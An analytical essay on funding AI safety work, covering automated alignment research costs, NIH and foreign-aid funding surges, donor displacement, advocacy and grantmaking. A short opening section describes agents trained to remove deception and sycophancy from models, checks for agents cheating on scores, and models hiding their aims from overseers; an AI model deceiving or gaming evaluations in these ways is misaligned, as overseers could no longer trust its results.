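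The best evidence that they can is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. These included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests hidden in clever wording. For each behaviour, five agents read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model out of it, and tested them in GPU runs of about half an hour. A separate program scored the results, and the agents used the scores to try again for up to 48 hours. Methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks didn't count.

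For all ten behaviours, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts.

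The agents were also cheap:

| | AI agents | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | About $4 | $150 |
| Longest possible time | 5 agents for 48 hours on each of 7 behaviours | 28 people for 8 hours |
| Highest total cost | $6,720 | $33,600 |

These totals leave out GPUs and the time people spent building the system. Even so, they show how much work money could buy on problems of this kind. At $4 an hour, Resolution's conditional $52 million would pay for nearly 1,500 agents running continuously for a year.

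Spending so much usefully would require very many suitable problems. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that researchers already knew how to measure, and people selected and checked the tests. The choice of tests mattered a lot, because when agents worked towards a single test, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. Human guidance mattered much less once the tests were in place, and agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

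Somebody also has to check the results. A million dollars would pay for the agents' time in about 1,040 runs of this size, which would produce about 156,000 methods. If an experienced researcher spent one day examining only the winning method from each run, the work would take more than four and a half working years and cost about $1.4 million at $300,000 a year. On these assumptions, checking would cost more than the agents, and it would require experienced researchers, whom the field is already short of. Automated checks would reduce the work, and Chen and colleagues used AI to inspect every method's code for cheating. But they designed the task so that an objective score could expose most failures.

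Many important safety problems have no such score. Nobody has an answer key for whether a model more capable than its overseers is hiding its aims, so an agent could produce a convincing but mistaken solution that people accept. Resolution shares this worry and isn't confident that automation will work in time. It thinks the best human researchers are still better than AI at choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and it wants to check theory and experiments against each other. But AI has been improving quickly, and Chen and colleagues' result suggests that this advantage is already small on problems with clear measures of success.

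Funders don't need to settle this before paying for more computing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models that anyone can download. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Nvidia has promised British safety researchers $50 million of computing power a year for five years. Access to the best models may be harder to buy. Resolution expects AI companies to keep some of them from the public for long periods, and to share them only with outside groups that have strong security, if at all.

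Software for automating research can also lose its value quickly. The founder who closed his start-up in 2026 had spent about $30,000 on computing to improve his system's score on a set of AI research tasks. Newer models soon matched the result, and AI companies added several of his system's features to their own products. A nonprofit that wants to spend heavily on automation may therefore do better to buy agents from these companies and have its own staff choose problems, build tests and check answers.

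## What happened when other fields received money quickly

Most of the large AI safety grants of 2025 and 2026 are too recent for anyone to know what they achieved. Economists have had much longer to study government research budgets and foreign aid, which have sometimes risen just as suddenly. Both resemble AI safety in that experienced people are scarce, training takes years and a few funders pay for much of the work. But AI safety can draw on a large pool of machine learning researchers who already have most of the technical skills.

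### How much of the money goes into higher pay

A government that suddenly wants more research mostly has to pay people who are already scientists. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data to study how federal research spending affected scientists' pay. Salaries make up most of the cost of research, and higher pay does little to increase the supply of scientists, so a significant part of the extra spending went into raises. Pay rose most for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who often worked on defence. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, a column that draws on the study.

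Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If so, a budget increase that seemed to buy $100 million of extra research bought $67 million to $77 million, which is a substantial loss, though most of the money still paid for research.

The split of new money between higher pay and more research depends on the elasticity of supply, ε, which is the percentage rise in the number of researchers when pay rises by 1 per cent. If a field's salary budget grows slightly, a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the increase goes to hiring more researchers and the rest goes to raising pay. The fraction spent on hiring is a third if the elasticity is 0.5 and four-fifths if it is 4.

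The supply of machine learning engineers to AI safety is probably elastic, because AI companies employ so many that a nonprofit can hire a few dozen at the going rate without changing it. Researchers with several years' experience in alignment are more like the aeronautical engineers, because there are few of them and one funder's grants are large enough to affect their pay. The high salaries that Resolution advertises may be an early sign that grants are raising pay, though AI companies were already competing for the same people.

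Higher pay also affects employers who receive none of the new money. *Rerouting the pork barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, who have to pay electrical engineers more when the government is hiring them too. In AI safety, university groups and small nonprofits without a large grant are in the same position. Goolsbee treats the private research that firms give up as a drawback of the policy. A safety donor might disagree if the researchers drawn into safety would otherwise have been making AI systems more capable.

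### What it costs to draw scientists to a new subject

Machine learning researchers can only help AI safety if they are willing to change subject. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how willing biomedical scientists are to do this, using data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The NIH usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen. Myers compared the topics of these calls for applications with each scientist's earlier work to see who applied, allowing for how much competition scientists expected.

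Scientists mostly applied to calls close to their existing work. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Offering more money also attracted applicants, but mattered much less than similarity.

According to the abstract of an earlier version of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a starting amount of about $330,000 a year.

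Myers also found that the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. Whether the cost is worthwhile also depends on how much a researcher is worth to the field. In the production model with $600 million and 150 researchers, one more researcher was worth $4 million, so an extra $1 million a year would be cheap if it brought in someone who could do the work. In Myers's study, however, $1 million only moved a scientist to a topic close to their existing research.

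Switching is probably easier in machine learning. A biologist may have equipment, cell lines and staff for one subject, while someone who trains language models can study their safety with much the same code and chips. Some safety work, such as interpretability, is close to what many machine learning researchers already do. MATS's interviewees expected experimental researchers from outside the field to need six months or more of retraining, which is still a short time in a scientific career.

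But Myers studied scientists who could usually keep their jobs whichever grant they pursued. A machine learning researcher at a company may have to resign and give up salary and shares to work for a safety nonprofit. Myers's estimates don't include the cost of changing employer, which could be higher than the cost of changing subject.

Because similarity is important, funders may be able to attract more applicants cheaply by describing safety problems in terms that machine learning researchers already use. The risk is that people will propose projects they already planned to do and add a paragraph about safety.

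### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the NIH's budget rose from about $14 billion to $27 billion, an increase of 66 per cent after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. Congress then added 3 per cent in 2004, 2.2 per cent in 2005 and essentially nothing in 2006 or 2007. By 2007, rising costs had cut the budget's purchasing power by 10.9 per cent. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) traces the effects on scientists.

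The table covers the NIH's main grants for individual researchers, which let scientists run their own laboratories.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications from people who had never had one | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards to them | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Applications from people who had | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards to them | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
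| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

During the NIH funding boom, experienced scientists applied more often and won proportionately more grants. Newcomers submitted 23 per cent more applications but won only 11 per cent more awards, and by 2006 they were winning fewer than before the boom. One reason is that the NIH used much of the money to make grants larger. From 1997 to 2003 it increased the number of awards for new projects by 30 per cent and their average size by 59 per cent, before adjusting for inflation.

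Scientists applied to the NIH more often as their odds of winning a grant fell. They made 1.7 submissions for each new-project award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. The share of winners who succeeded at the first attempt fell from 51 to 28 per cent, and revising a proposal could delay a project by about a year. Reviewers therefore had more proposals to read at a time when the NIH had less money to award. If AI safety funding fell, its grantmakers could likewise become busier.

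Laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts), many of them from abroad, while the number of scientists running laboratories barely changed. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 per cent of the larger number in the 2000s to find positions in academic research. The NIH also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9 per cent.

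The doubling didn't cause all of this. The number of postdocs per tenured professor in the life sciences had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999. The average age at which scientists won their first main grant rose from 37.3 in the mid-1980s to 42.9 in 2005, but it had been rising since at least 1970. The pressure also continued after the NIH adjusted to its new budget. Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?*, an interview with Mike Lauer, who ran the NIH's outside funding from 2015 to 2025, gives the NIH's success rate as 10 per cent, compared with 60 per cent at one time.

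The crisis is surprising because the NIH still had much more money than before the boom. The same two economists' figures show a rise of 66 per cent followed by a fall of 10.9 per cent, which left the budget about 48 per cent larger than at the start. These figures don't support their claim in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the later decline "largely undid" the increase.

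A simple model from Freeman and Van Reenen helps to explain why a field can be richer than before and still have no room for the people it has trained:

K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1)

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5 per cent of them a year and wants to reach 2,000 in five years. It has to replace the people who leave and add 200 more each year, so it needs 250 recruits in the first year and 290 in the fifth. After that, it needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000. If the training programmes kept running at the same size, about two-thirds of their graduates would have no job to go to, even without a budget cut.

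If the field took ten years to double instead, it would need 195 recruits in the final year, so the drop to 100 would be smaller. Freeman and Van Reenen also argue that disruption grows faster than the pace of expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people added each year, doubling in ten years causes half as much total disruption as doubling in five.

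Under the slower plan, the field in this example would also do about 2,500 fewer researcher-years of work over the first ten years. That might be acceptable in medicine, where a discovery in year 12 is still useful, but someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has good reason to accept a lot of disruption.

It's hard to tell how much extra science the NIH got for its money. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the basic research budget, but their share of American scientific papers didn't increase. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though it helped younger scientists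 more. None of this shows what would have happened without the doubling, and counting papers misses improvements in quality. Scientists who narrowly missed a grant may also have found money elsewhere.

AI safety funding has recently grown faster than the NIH's did. The NIH's budget rose by about 14 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, while Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants more than tripled between 2024 and 2025. Freeman and Van Reenen call the NIH "the 800-pound gorilla" of its field, and Coefficient Giving is similarly dominant in AI safety. Fellowships already produce far more graduates than there are advertised jobs, so AI safety may have a surplus of trainees even while its funding is still rising.

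Those trainees have better alternatives than the postdocs did. Someone who finishes a three-month fellowship and can't find a safety job can usually go back to software or machine learning, while a biologist may have spent ten years preparing for a post that doesn't exist. A slowdown would therefore hurt AI safety trainees less, but the field would still lose them. Funding can also stop more abruptly than it did at the NIH, as it did for FTX's grantees in 2022. Freeman and Van Reenen suggested adding a little to each grant for a reserve that would support researchers when growth ends, and AI safety donors could do the same.

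### How much aid a country can use

In 2003 the United States was planning to give $5 billion a year to perhaps 20 poor countries through a new programme, the Millennium Challenge Account. Clemens and Radelet (2003) asked whether the countries could use it. They used the term "absorptive capacity" in the same sense as AI safety funders. (In business research it usually has the meaning that Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal gave it in 1990, a firm's ability to learn from outside knowledge.)

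Clemens and Radelet collected eight studies that had both found a positive link between aid and economic growth and tested whether it weakened as aid increased. Most of the studies estimated an equation in which aid contributes bA − cA² to growth, where A is aid as a percentage of GDP. This contribution peaks when A = b/(2c). In one study of 54 countries, b was 0.314 and c was 0.008, so extra aid stopped adding to growth at about 20 per cent of GDP. Most of the studies put this saturation point between 15 and 45 per cent.

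A sensible donor would stop long before the saturation point. With the same numbers, an extra dollar does half as much good as the first once aid reaches about 10 per cent of GDP. A donor who wouldn't accept less than that would put the country's absorptive capacity at about 10 per cent of GDP, which is half its saturation point.

Economists dispute these estimates, partly because donors often give more to countries in trouble, which can make aid look useless or harmful even when it helped. Timing also matters, since a road may raise growth in a few years, while a vaccination campaign may take decades. *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (Clemens, Radelet and colleagues) reanalysed three influential studies that had disagreed. It allowed time for aid to work, compared each country with its own past and, in some tests, left out aid that wouldn't be expected to raise growth within a few years.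 Extra aid worth one per cent of GDP was typically followed by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more annual growth per person, and the benefit ran out once aid reached roughly 15 to 25 per cent of GDP.

The choice of years made a large difference. When Clemens and colleagues used one study's original data, from 1981 to 2000, most of their tests showed no clear benefit. Adding the 1970s and the early 2000s made the results look much more like those from the other studies.

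Roodman's *The Anarchy of Numbers* (2004) had already put seven prominent studies through 19 tests, each of which generally changed one thing, such as the definition of aid or the years covered. The claim that aid works better in countries with good policies held up worst, and the claim that it works better outside the tropics held up best. One set of estimates in Clemens and Radelet's chapter put the saturation point for aid at 43 per cent of GDP in a country with good policies and 19 per cent in one with poor policies. Better-run countries may well be able to use more aid, but Roodman's results make these figures weak evidence for it.

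tralac's *Does foreign aid have a positive effect on growth?* describes a way round some of these problems. Countries whose income passes a threshold set by the World Bank lose much of their aid, an average of 59 per cent as a share of national income, because other donors tend to follow the bank. Researchers used this drop to estimate the effect of aid on growth and found that it was substantial and positive. That strengthens the case that aid can work, but it doesn't tell donors how much is too much.

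The percentages don't apply to AI safety, because aid supplements an economy that already exists, while grants may pay for almost everything a safety nonprofit does. The bottlenecks are more similar. Clemens and Radelet list shortages of senior officials' time, talented administrators, doctors and warehouses, and point out that aid can relieve some of these shortages faster than others. Building a warehouse takes less time than training a public health specialist, just as a research nonprofit can get more computing power sooner than it can get another supervisor.

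They also blame donors for part of the problem. Many poor countries deal with dozens of donors, each with its own procedures and reporting rules, and some receive more than a thousand visiting missions a year. The officials who meet these visitors are often the ones the country can least spare. AI safety organisations have had less of this trouble because they have few large funders, but that could change when Anthropic's shareholders begin to give. Coefficient Giving asks for about 20 hours of a recipient's time. Ten new donors who each asked for as much would take up five working weeks, much of it probably the director's. Donors could avoid this by sharing one investigation, but any mistake in it could then mislead all of them.

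## Where one more donation does most

One funder already pays for much of the work in AI safety. Suppose a new donor gives a nonprofit $100,000, and the nonprofit's largest funder responds by giving it $100,000 less. The nonprofit's budget is unchanged, so the donor has in effect paid for whatever the funder does with the money it saved. This effect, called displacement, can matter more to a donor than whether the field as a whole is short of money.

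### What a gift is worth when another funder reacts

Let p be the probability that the large funder would otherwise have filled the gap. Let r be the value of the gift at the recipient, and f the value of the money it frees. The gift is then worth

(1 − p) × r + p × f

Suppose that for one group p, the chance of displacement, is 0.7, r is 1, and the freed money is worth 0.5 because it waits in a queue. A gift to that group is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.65. A second group does slightly weaker work, but the large funder can't support it, so p is zero and a gift there is worth the full 0.8. The donor should choose the second group unless the chance of displacement at the first is below 40 per cent.

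GiveWell does this calculation for global health grants. Its example in *The fungibility question* is a programme that gives children preventive malaria drugs. GiveWell thought there was a 20 per cent chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65 per cent chance in Togo. It estimated that one of these funders' money would do about 14 per cent as much good in its other uses as in the malaria programme. If that holds for both funders, a grant keeps 83 per cent of its value in Sokoto and 44 per cent in Togo after allowing for the chance that it displaces their money. GiveWell rated the programme nearly three times as cost-effective in Sokoto as in Togo, and displacement accounts for a little under a factor of two.

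GiveWell has said that its estimates of how likely other funders are to support a programme are necessarily subjective guesses. It has occasionally checked whether programmes it turned down found money elsewhere. AI safety donors could do the same with groups they turn down.

The value of freed money is even harder to guess in AI safety, because some of it may not be spent in time to matter. *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* models this for a large funder's global health budget. The funder spends a fixed share of its original capital each year, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive before it finishes. If the funder needs 20 years and AGI arrives after five, it will have spent a quarter of its money. In the example above, f would fall from 0.5 to about 0.13, and the gift would be worth 0.39 instead of 0.65. But a funder that expects AGI soon can spend faster,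 as Coefficient Giving has been doing.

A gift can also attract other money. Some organisations limit the share of their budget that comes from Good Ventures, so each dollar from someone else may let them accept another dollar from Good Ventures. In that case p is −1, and the formula gives 2r − f. If r is 1 and f is 0.5, the gift is worth 1.5 rather than 2, because Good Ventures' dollar would have done some good elsewhere.

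### Why a good organisation still has a gap

Muehlhauser's four reasons why an organisation that Coefficient Giving admires might still need money have very different implications for a donor:

| Reason for the gap | Chance the large funder would fill it | What the gift mostly buys |
|---|---|---|
| The group wants other donors | Near zero | Extra work, and perhaps matching money |
| The next dollar falls below the funding bar | Near zero unless the bar changes | Extra work that the funder thinks less valuable |
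| The group's needs are new | Moderate, and higher after the next review | An earlier start |
| The renewal is waiting in a queue | High | An earlier start |

A donation can be valuable because it lets a group start sooner. Suppose a group would receive $1 million from Coefficient Giving in nine months, and a donor gives it $1 million today. The group can hire nine months sooner, and Coefficient Giving later has $1 million to use elsewhere. A loan repaid from the later grant would let the group hire just as early and return the donor's money, provided the grant arrives.

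Funding gaps can close quickly. In January 2025, Todd thought Open Philanthropy was probably giving too little to groups such as FAR AI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the group won more than $30 million in commitments that year, with Coefficient Giving among the main supporters. Someone who gave in January may therefore have mostly helped FAR AI get money sooner, though nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

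Donors usually can't tell which row of the table they are in. One reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little staff time and stop the two funders from misreading each other. Meanwhile, a donor can ask the organisation whether it has asked its main funder for the money and what the funder said. The organisation has an incentive to say that nobody else will pay, so the donor may want to ask the funder too.

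### Do outside donors get two to five times as much?

Coefficient Giving said in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities it believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Marginal funding means the last dollars Good Ventures spends, which do less good than its average grant.

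Coefficient Giving gave four reasons but no calculation:

- Some excellent projects fall outside what Good Ventures wants to fund, including some conservative policy groups.
- Policy groups benefit from funders who suit their political or national setting, and many organisations want to depend less on Good Ventures.
- A field with one dominant funder inherits its mistakes, which other donors can correct.
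- AI safety has too little money overall. Philanthropy to limit climate change came to $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024.

The last reason supports more giving by everyone, including Good Ventures, so it can't explain why an outside donor's dollar would do more than one from Good Ventures. The third is plausible but hard to quantify, because a funder can't list its own blind spots. The estimate must therefore rest mainly on the first two.

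A donation could do several times as much good at a group that Good Ventures doesn't fund as at one that it does. Suppose two equally good groups receive the same amount from other donors, but Good Ventures supplies half of the first group's budget and gives nothing to the second. The second then has half as much money, so if returns are logarithmic, its next dollar does twice as much good. If Good Ventures supplies 80 per cent of the first group's budget, as it did for many organisations, the next dollar at the second does five times as much. This assumes that the neglected group is just as good and that no other donor has noticed the gap.

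Matching can't produce such a multiplier by itself. Measured in Good Ventures' marginal dollars, f is 1, so a gift that unlocks an equal amount is worth 2r − 1. If the recipient's work is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, the match adds nothing. The gift is worth 2 only if the work is 1.5 times as good as that grant, and 5 only if it is three times as good.

Coefficient Giving also had a reason to favor a high figure. It was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and seeking others who would give at least $250,000 a year. But it was also admitting that its largest funding partner's last dollars did less good than other people's could, and it recommended two independent advisers, Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

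The estimate may also be out of date. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and expects to make about $1 billion in 2026. The multiplier may have risen for groups that Good Ventures still can't support if Good Ventures' last dollar now does less good, but it has fallen if other donors have since filled the best funding gaps. The claim was also about opportunities that Coefficient Giving had picked, so it may not apply to a donor who chooses alone.

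### Political advocacy

In the US, donors can deduct gifts to charities, known as 501(c)(3) organisations, but the law limits how much these charities can lobby and bars them from election campaigns. 501(c)(4) organisations can lobby without limit and do some campaigning, but donors can't deduct gifts to them.

The 2026 essay *Stop donating to AI safety research* urged individual donors to fund advocacy instead. It argued that companies can ignore safety research unless the law makes them use it, and that regulation would also give researchers more time. Eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which the essay described as the biggest AI safety advocacy group, spent $310,000. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving gave MATS nearly $40 million.

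The essay also includes the tax cost of giving to a lobbying group instead of a charity. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can't deduct the first $25,000. Deducting the other $975,000 saves 35 per cent of it in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. A gift to a lobbying group isn't deductible, so the same $658,750 is all the group would receive. Giving to the group is better only if each dollar there does at least 1.5 times as much good.

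The bar for lobbying may be higher for Anthropic's employees. Canelakes reports that the company matches some of their pledges by up to three to one, and according to the essay, corporate matching schemes generally can't support 501(c)(4) groups significantly. At the full match, a $1 million gift to charity brings in $4 million altogether. If Anthropic's scheme has the same limit, a dollar of lobbying would have to do about six times as much good as a dollar of charity to be the better gift. The exact figure depends on capital gains tax, which the calculation leaves out.

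The lobbying figures make advocacy look more neglected than it is. Technology companies lobby on many subjects besides AI safety, and one group's lobbying spending leaves out most of what the safety side spends on politics. The essay itself mentions that Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million to start. Its count of only three policy grants among Coefficient Giving's 158 in 2025 came from a search for the word "policy". A reader named five more, each above $1 million, though as far as the essay's author knew, all went to charities.

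Foundations can fund lobbying groups for non-partisan work if they follow extra rules, and Coefficient Giving gave $3 million to one, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024. The legal barrier therefore matters less than the essay suggests. A commenter pointed out that charities such as Palisade and PauseAI, which campaign but can legally take foundation money, are short of funds too. The same commenter's *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) calls policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. If charities that campaign have the same trouble raising money, large funders' caution about campaigning probably explains more of the funding gap than tax law does.

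Advocacy may also be short of people who can use the money. Leicht argues in *The flood* that when Anthropic looked for a political group to support, only a few had credible political operatives in charge. Money and influence then gathered around one strategy, which made it harder for others to start. Yet one reader of the essay, who had five or six years' experience in lobbying, had found only one or two suitable vacancies in Britain over the previous six to 12 months. Both could be true if advocacy lacks organisations more than it lacks staff. A donor might then do more good by backing a new group with experienced leaders than by giving more to the largest one.

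Gifts to politicians and political action committees might do even more good. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on such gifts, thinks the best are about five times as valuable as gifts to the best 501(c)(4) groups. His specific advice is private, but *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* invites American permanent residents who can give at least $20,000 to ask for details. His estimate shouldn't be multiplied by Coefficient Giving's 2 to 5 to compare political gifts with Good Ventures' last dollar, because each figure is one adviser's judgement of their own recommendations and the two don't share a baseline.

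Campaign gifts are also public, which can embarrass the candidate. Gifts to 501(c)(4) groups can stay private, but secrecy has drawbacks too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First Action for leaving some of its donors undisclosed. The group's largest disclosed individual donor, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000, thought withholding names was fairly standard. Even if it is, a movement that asks AI companies to be open about their risks is more vulnerable to this criticism than most.

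### Groups that large funders avoid

The same gift can be worth more from one donor than from another. For example, a group in Berlin that wants to influence European policy may not want most of its money to come from America. A European donor can help with that problem in a way that Good Ventures and other American donors can't.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund and members of its community, about $1.2 million in all:

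| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people |
| Future Matters, in Berlin | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 policy organisations |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | More manipulation tests, for the European AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London | $100,000 | Polling and publicity to defend Britain's AI safety institutions |
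| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard of comparable test results |

The two largest American funders of AI policy would struggle to replace the London grant without making a British campaign look foreign. It is harder to judge whether FAR AI needed its grant, because it had just won over $30 million in commitments. It could perhaps have paid for the tests itself, in which case the gift would in effect have freed money for its other work. Founders Pledge argued that the European AI Office needed the tests before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. If FAR AI's other money was restricted, the gift may have been the only way to meet that deadline.

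These tests also weaken the case for giving only to advocacy. Even after the European Union passed a law, its regulator needed researchers to work out how to measure what the law restricts.

A group may also lack money because informed people think it is weak. Suppose a donor values a group's work at 0.8, but an equally well-informed grantmaker has assessed it closely and values it at 0.4. If the donor gives both opinions equal weight, the estimate falls to 0.6, which is less than the 0.65 from the gift that another funder would probably have replaced. But if the grantmaker declined because the group is conservative or foreign, the refusal is not evidence about its quality, and the donor can keep the original estimate.

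### Small early grants

A busy grantmaker who can move $10 million by renewing one grant has little reason to spend a day on a $20,000 request. Small donors can fund such requests, especially if they already know the applicant. An early grant can also produce evidence that persuades a large funder to pay for the next stage. Displacement then helps the donor, who wants the large funder to take over.

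The donor's time is part of the cost. If someone whose time is worth $150 an hour spends 20 hours investigating a $20,000 grant, that adds $3,000, or 15 per cent of the gift. A donor who has worked with the applicant might need only two hours. But donors who fund only people they know will miss able outsiders, whom employers already overlook for the same reason. A grant can also be too small to be worth making, as the founder who spent 18 months on research software concluded.

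More funds now make grants of this size. BlueDot planned to increase its grantmaking from $400,000 to about $4 million in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. As these funds grow, a small donor's advantage depends more on knowing someone or something that the funds' staff don't.

### Pooled funds

Donors without the time to investigate can give through a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants. Their donations still displace other donors' money inside the fund. On Lightcone Commons, funders who want the same project split its cost, so a new donor who backs a popular project mainly frees the others' money for projects lower on their own lists. The best guide to what a new donation adds is therefore the grants the platform could not make with less money, which are usually less impressive than the ones it publicises. After the platform's fees, a donor who sets aside $1 million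 can give about $952,000.

A donor can also use a fund's research without donating to the fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists further funding opportunities from its 2024 round. Such a list saves donors a lot of work, and the fund has shown that it won't pay for these projects from that round's budget. But the list goes out of date, and another funder may have read it too.

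It also matters how recent a fund's track record is. The Long-Term Future Fund was once a natural choice for a small donor, but the *AI safety funder bulletin* describes it as in a transitional period, with possible delays and no recent report on its payouts. The bulletin expects the fund to give about $3 million in 2026, compared with $12 million in the 16 months to April 2023. A donor whose money must reach a project this winter should ask how long the managers expect to take. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which raised about $30 million over three years, specialises in urgent grants. Coefficient Giving said it was glad that this fund had supported technical research while its own grants lagged.

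### Paying for grantmakers and training

If grantmakers are scarce, paying for another one looks like an excellent use of money. Suppose a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year and makes possible $8 million of good grants that would otherwise be delayed. If the delay would halve the value of those grants, the grantmaker adds as much good as $4 million of grants made on time, more than 13 times the cost. A $300,000 donation would break even with a 7.5 per cent chance of adding such a grantmaker.

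Coefficient Giving doesn't need donations to pay its staff. It leaves posts empty because it can't find people it wants to hire, so a gift towards its salaries would almost entirely replace money it would have spent anyway. A donation has to produce a grantmaker who wouldn't otherwise have become one. One way is to give 20 promising people $50,000 each to distribute and see who does well. Most of that $1 million still reaches projects. If those projects are 80% as valuable as the ones a professional would have chosen, the test effectively costs $200,000. One successful grantmaker would justify that cost, but it takes time to see whether grants worked, and employers might still not hire the person.

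Donations to training face a similar problem. MATS and BlueDot already receive tens of millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving, which might well have paid for a few more fellowship places anyway. A donor could do more by paying for a research manager at a small organisation that has applicants it would hire but nobody to supervise them. Large training grants don't automatically cover that cost.

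### If money isn't the bottleneck, do donations still do good?

Donations can still be valuable when something other than money limits the field, unless money has run out of uses, as in the fixed-proportions model. The bottleneck is the input worth most to the field, but a donor needs to know how much a dollar would achieve here compared with elsewhere.

Suppose a dollar to AI safety once did ten times as much good as a dollar to another cause the donor cares about. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a tenfold increase in the safety budget cuts the value of the last dollar to about a third. That dollar would still do about three times as much good as a dollar to the other cause, even though researchers had become far scarcer than money. But if a dollar to AI safety had originally done only twice as much good, the donor would now prefer the other cause. Whether to give to AI safety therefore depends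 on how it compares with other causes, not only on whether money is the bottleneck.

The field's funding opportunities also change. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, an essay from February 2026, suggests that doubling the money in a cause might halve the value of the next dollar. That would follow if the supply of projects stayed the same. But Zvi, who helped choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2026, found more money and much better opportunities than before. One evaluator's impression is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the field attracting more able people.

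Donors can also fund outside researchers without first having to find them, because the Alignment Project accepts private funders. The AI Security Institute and its partners have £27 million for the project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Applications to the first round came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals got grants. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000, and funding the other 41 at the same rate would cost about £18 million. That is an upper limit, since some of the 41 were presumably weak.

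The case that another donation would do little is much stronger for particular organisations than for AI safety as a whole. If a nonprofit has just received a large grant and can't hire any faster, another $10,000 may only add to its reserves. A donor who hears that AI safety has plenty of money has reason to avoid that kind of gift and look harder for a group that can use the money soon.

### Earning to give or working directly

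Someone choosing between donating from a well-paid job and working in AI safety has to estimate how much they would add in each case, since their donations might displace another funder's money and their work might displace another candidate.

Suppose an engineer can donate $250,000 a year or take a research job in which their work is worth $1 million a year in donations. If the runner-up would have done 80 per cent as much, taking the job adds only $200,000. The runner-up is then free to do something else, worth perhaps $100,000 to the field, which brings the total to $300,000. The choice now depends on where the engineer would have given:

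| Choice | Yearly value to the field |
|---|---|
| Donate where another funder probably would have (0.65 per dollar) | $162,500 |
| Take a job that a good runner-up would have filled | $300,000 |
| Donate to a neglected group (2 per dollar) | $500,000 |
| Take a job that would have stayed empty | $1 million, less the cost of supervision |

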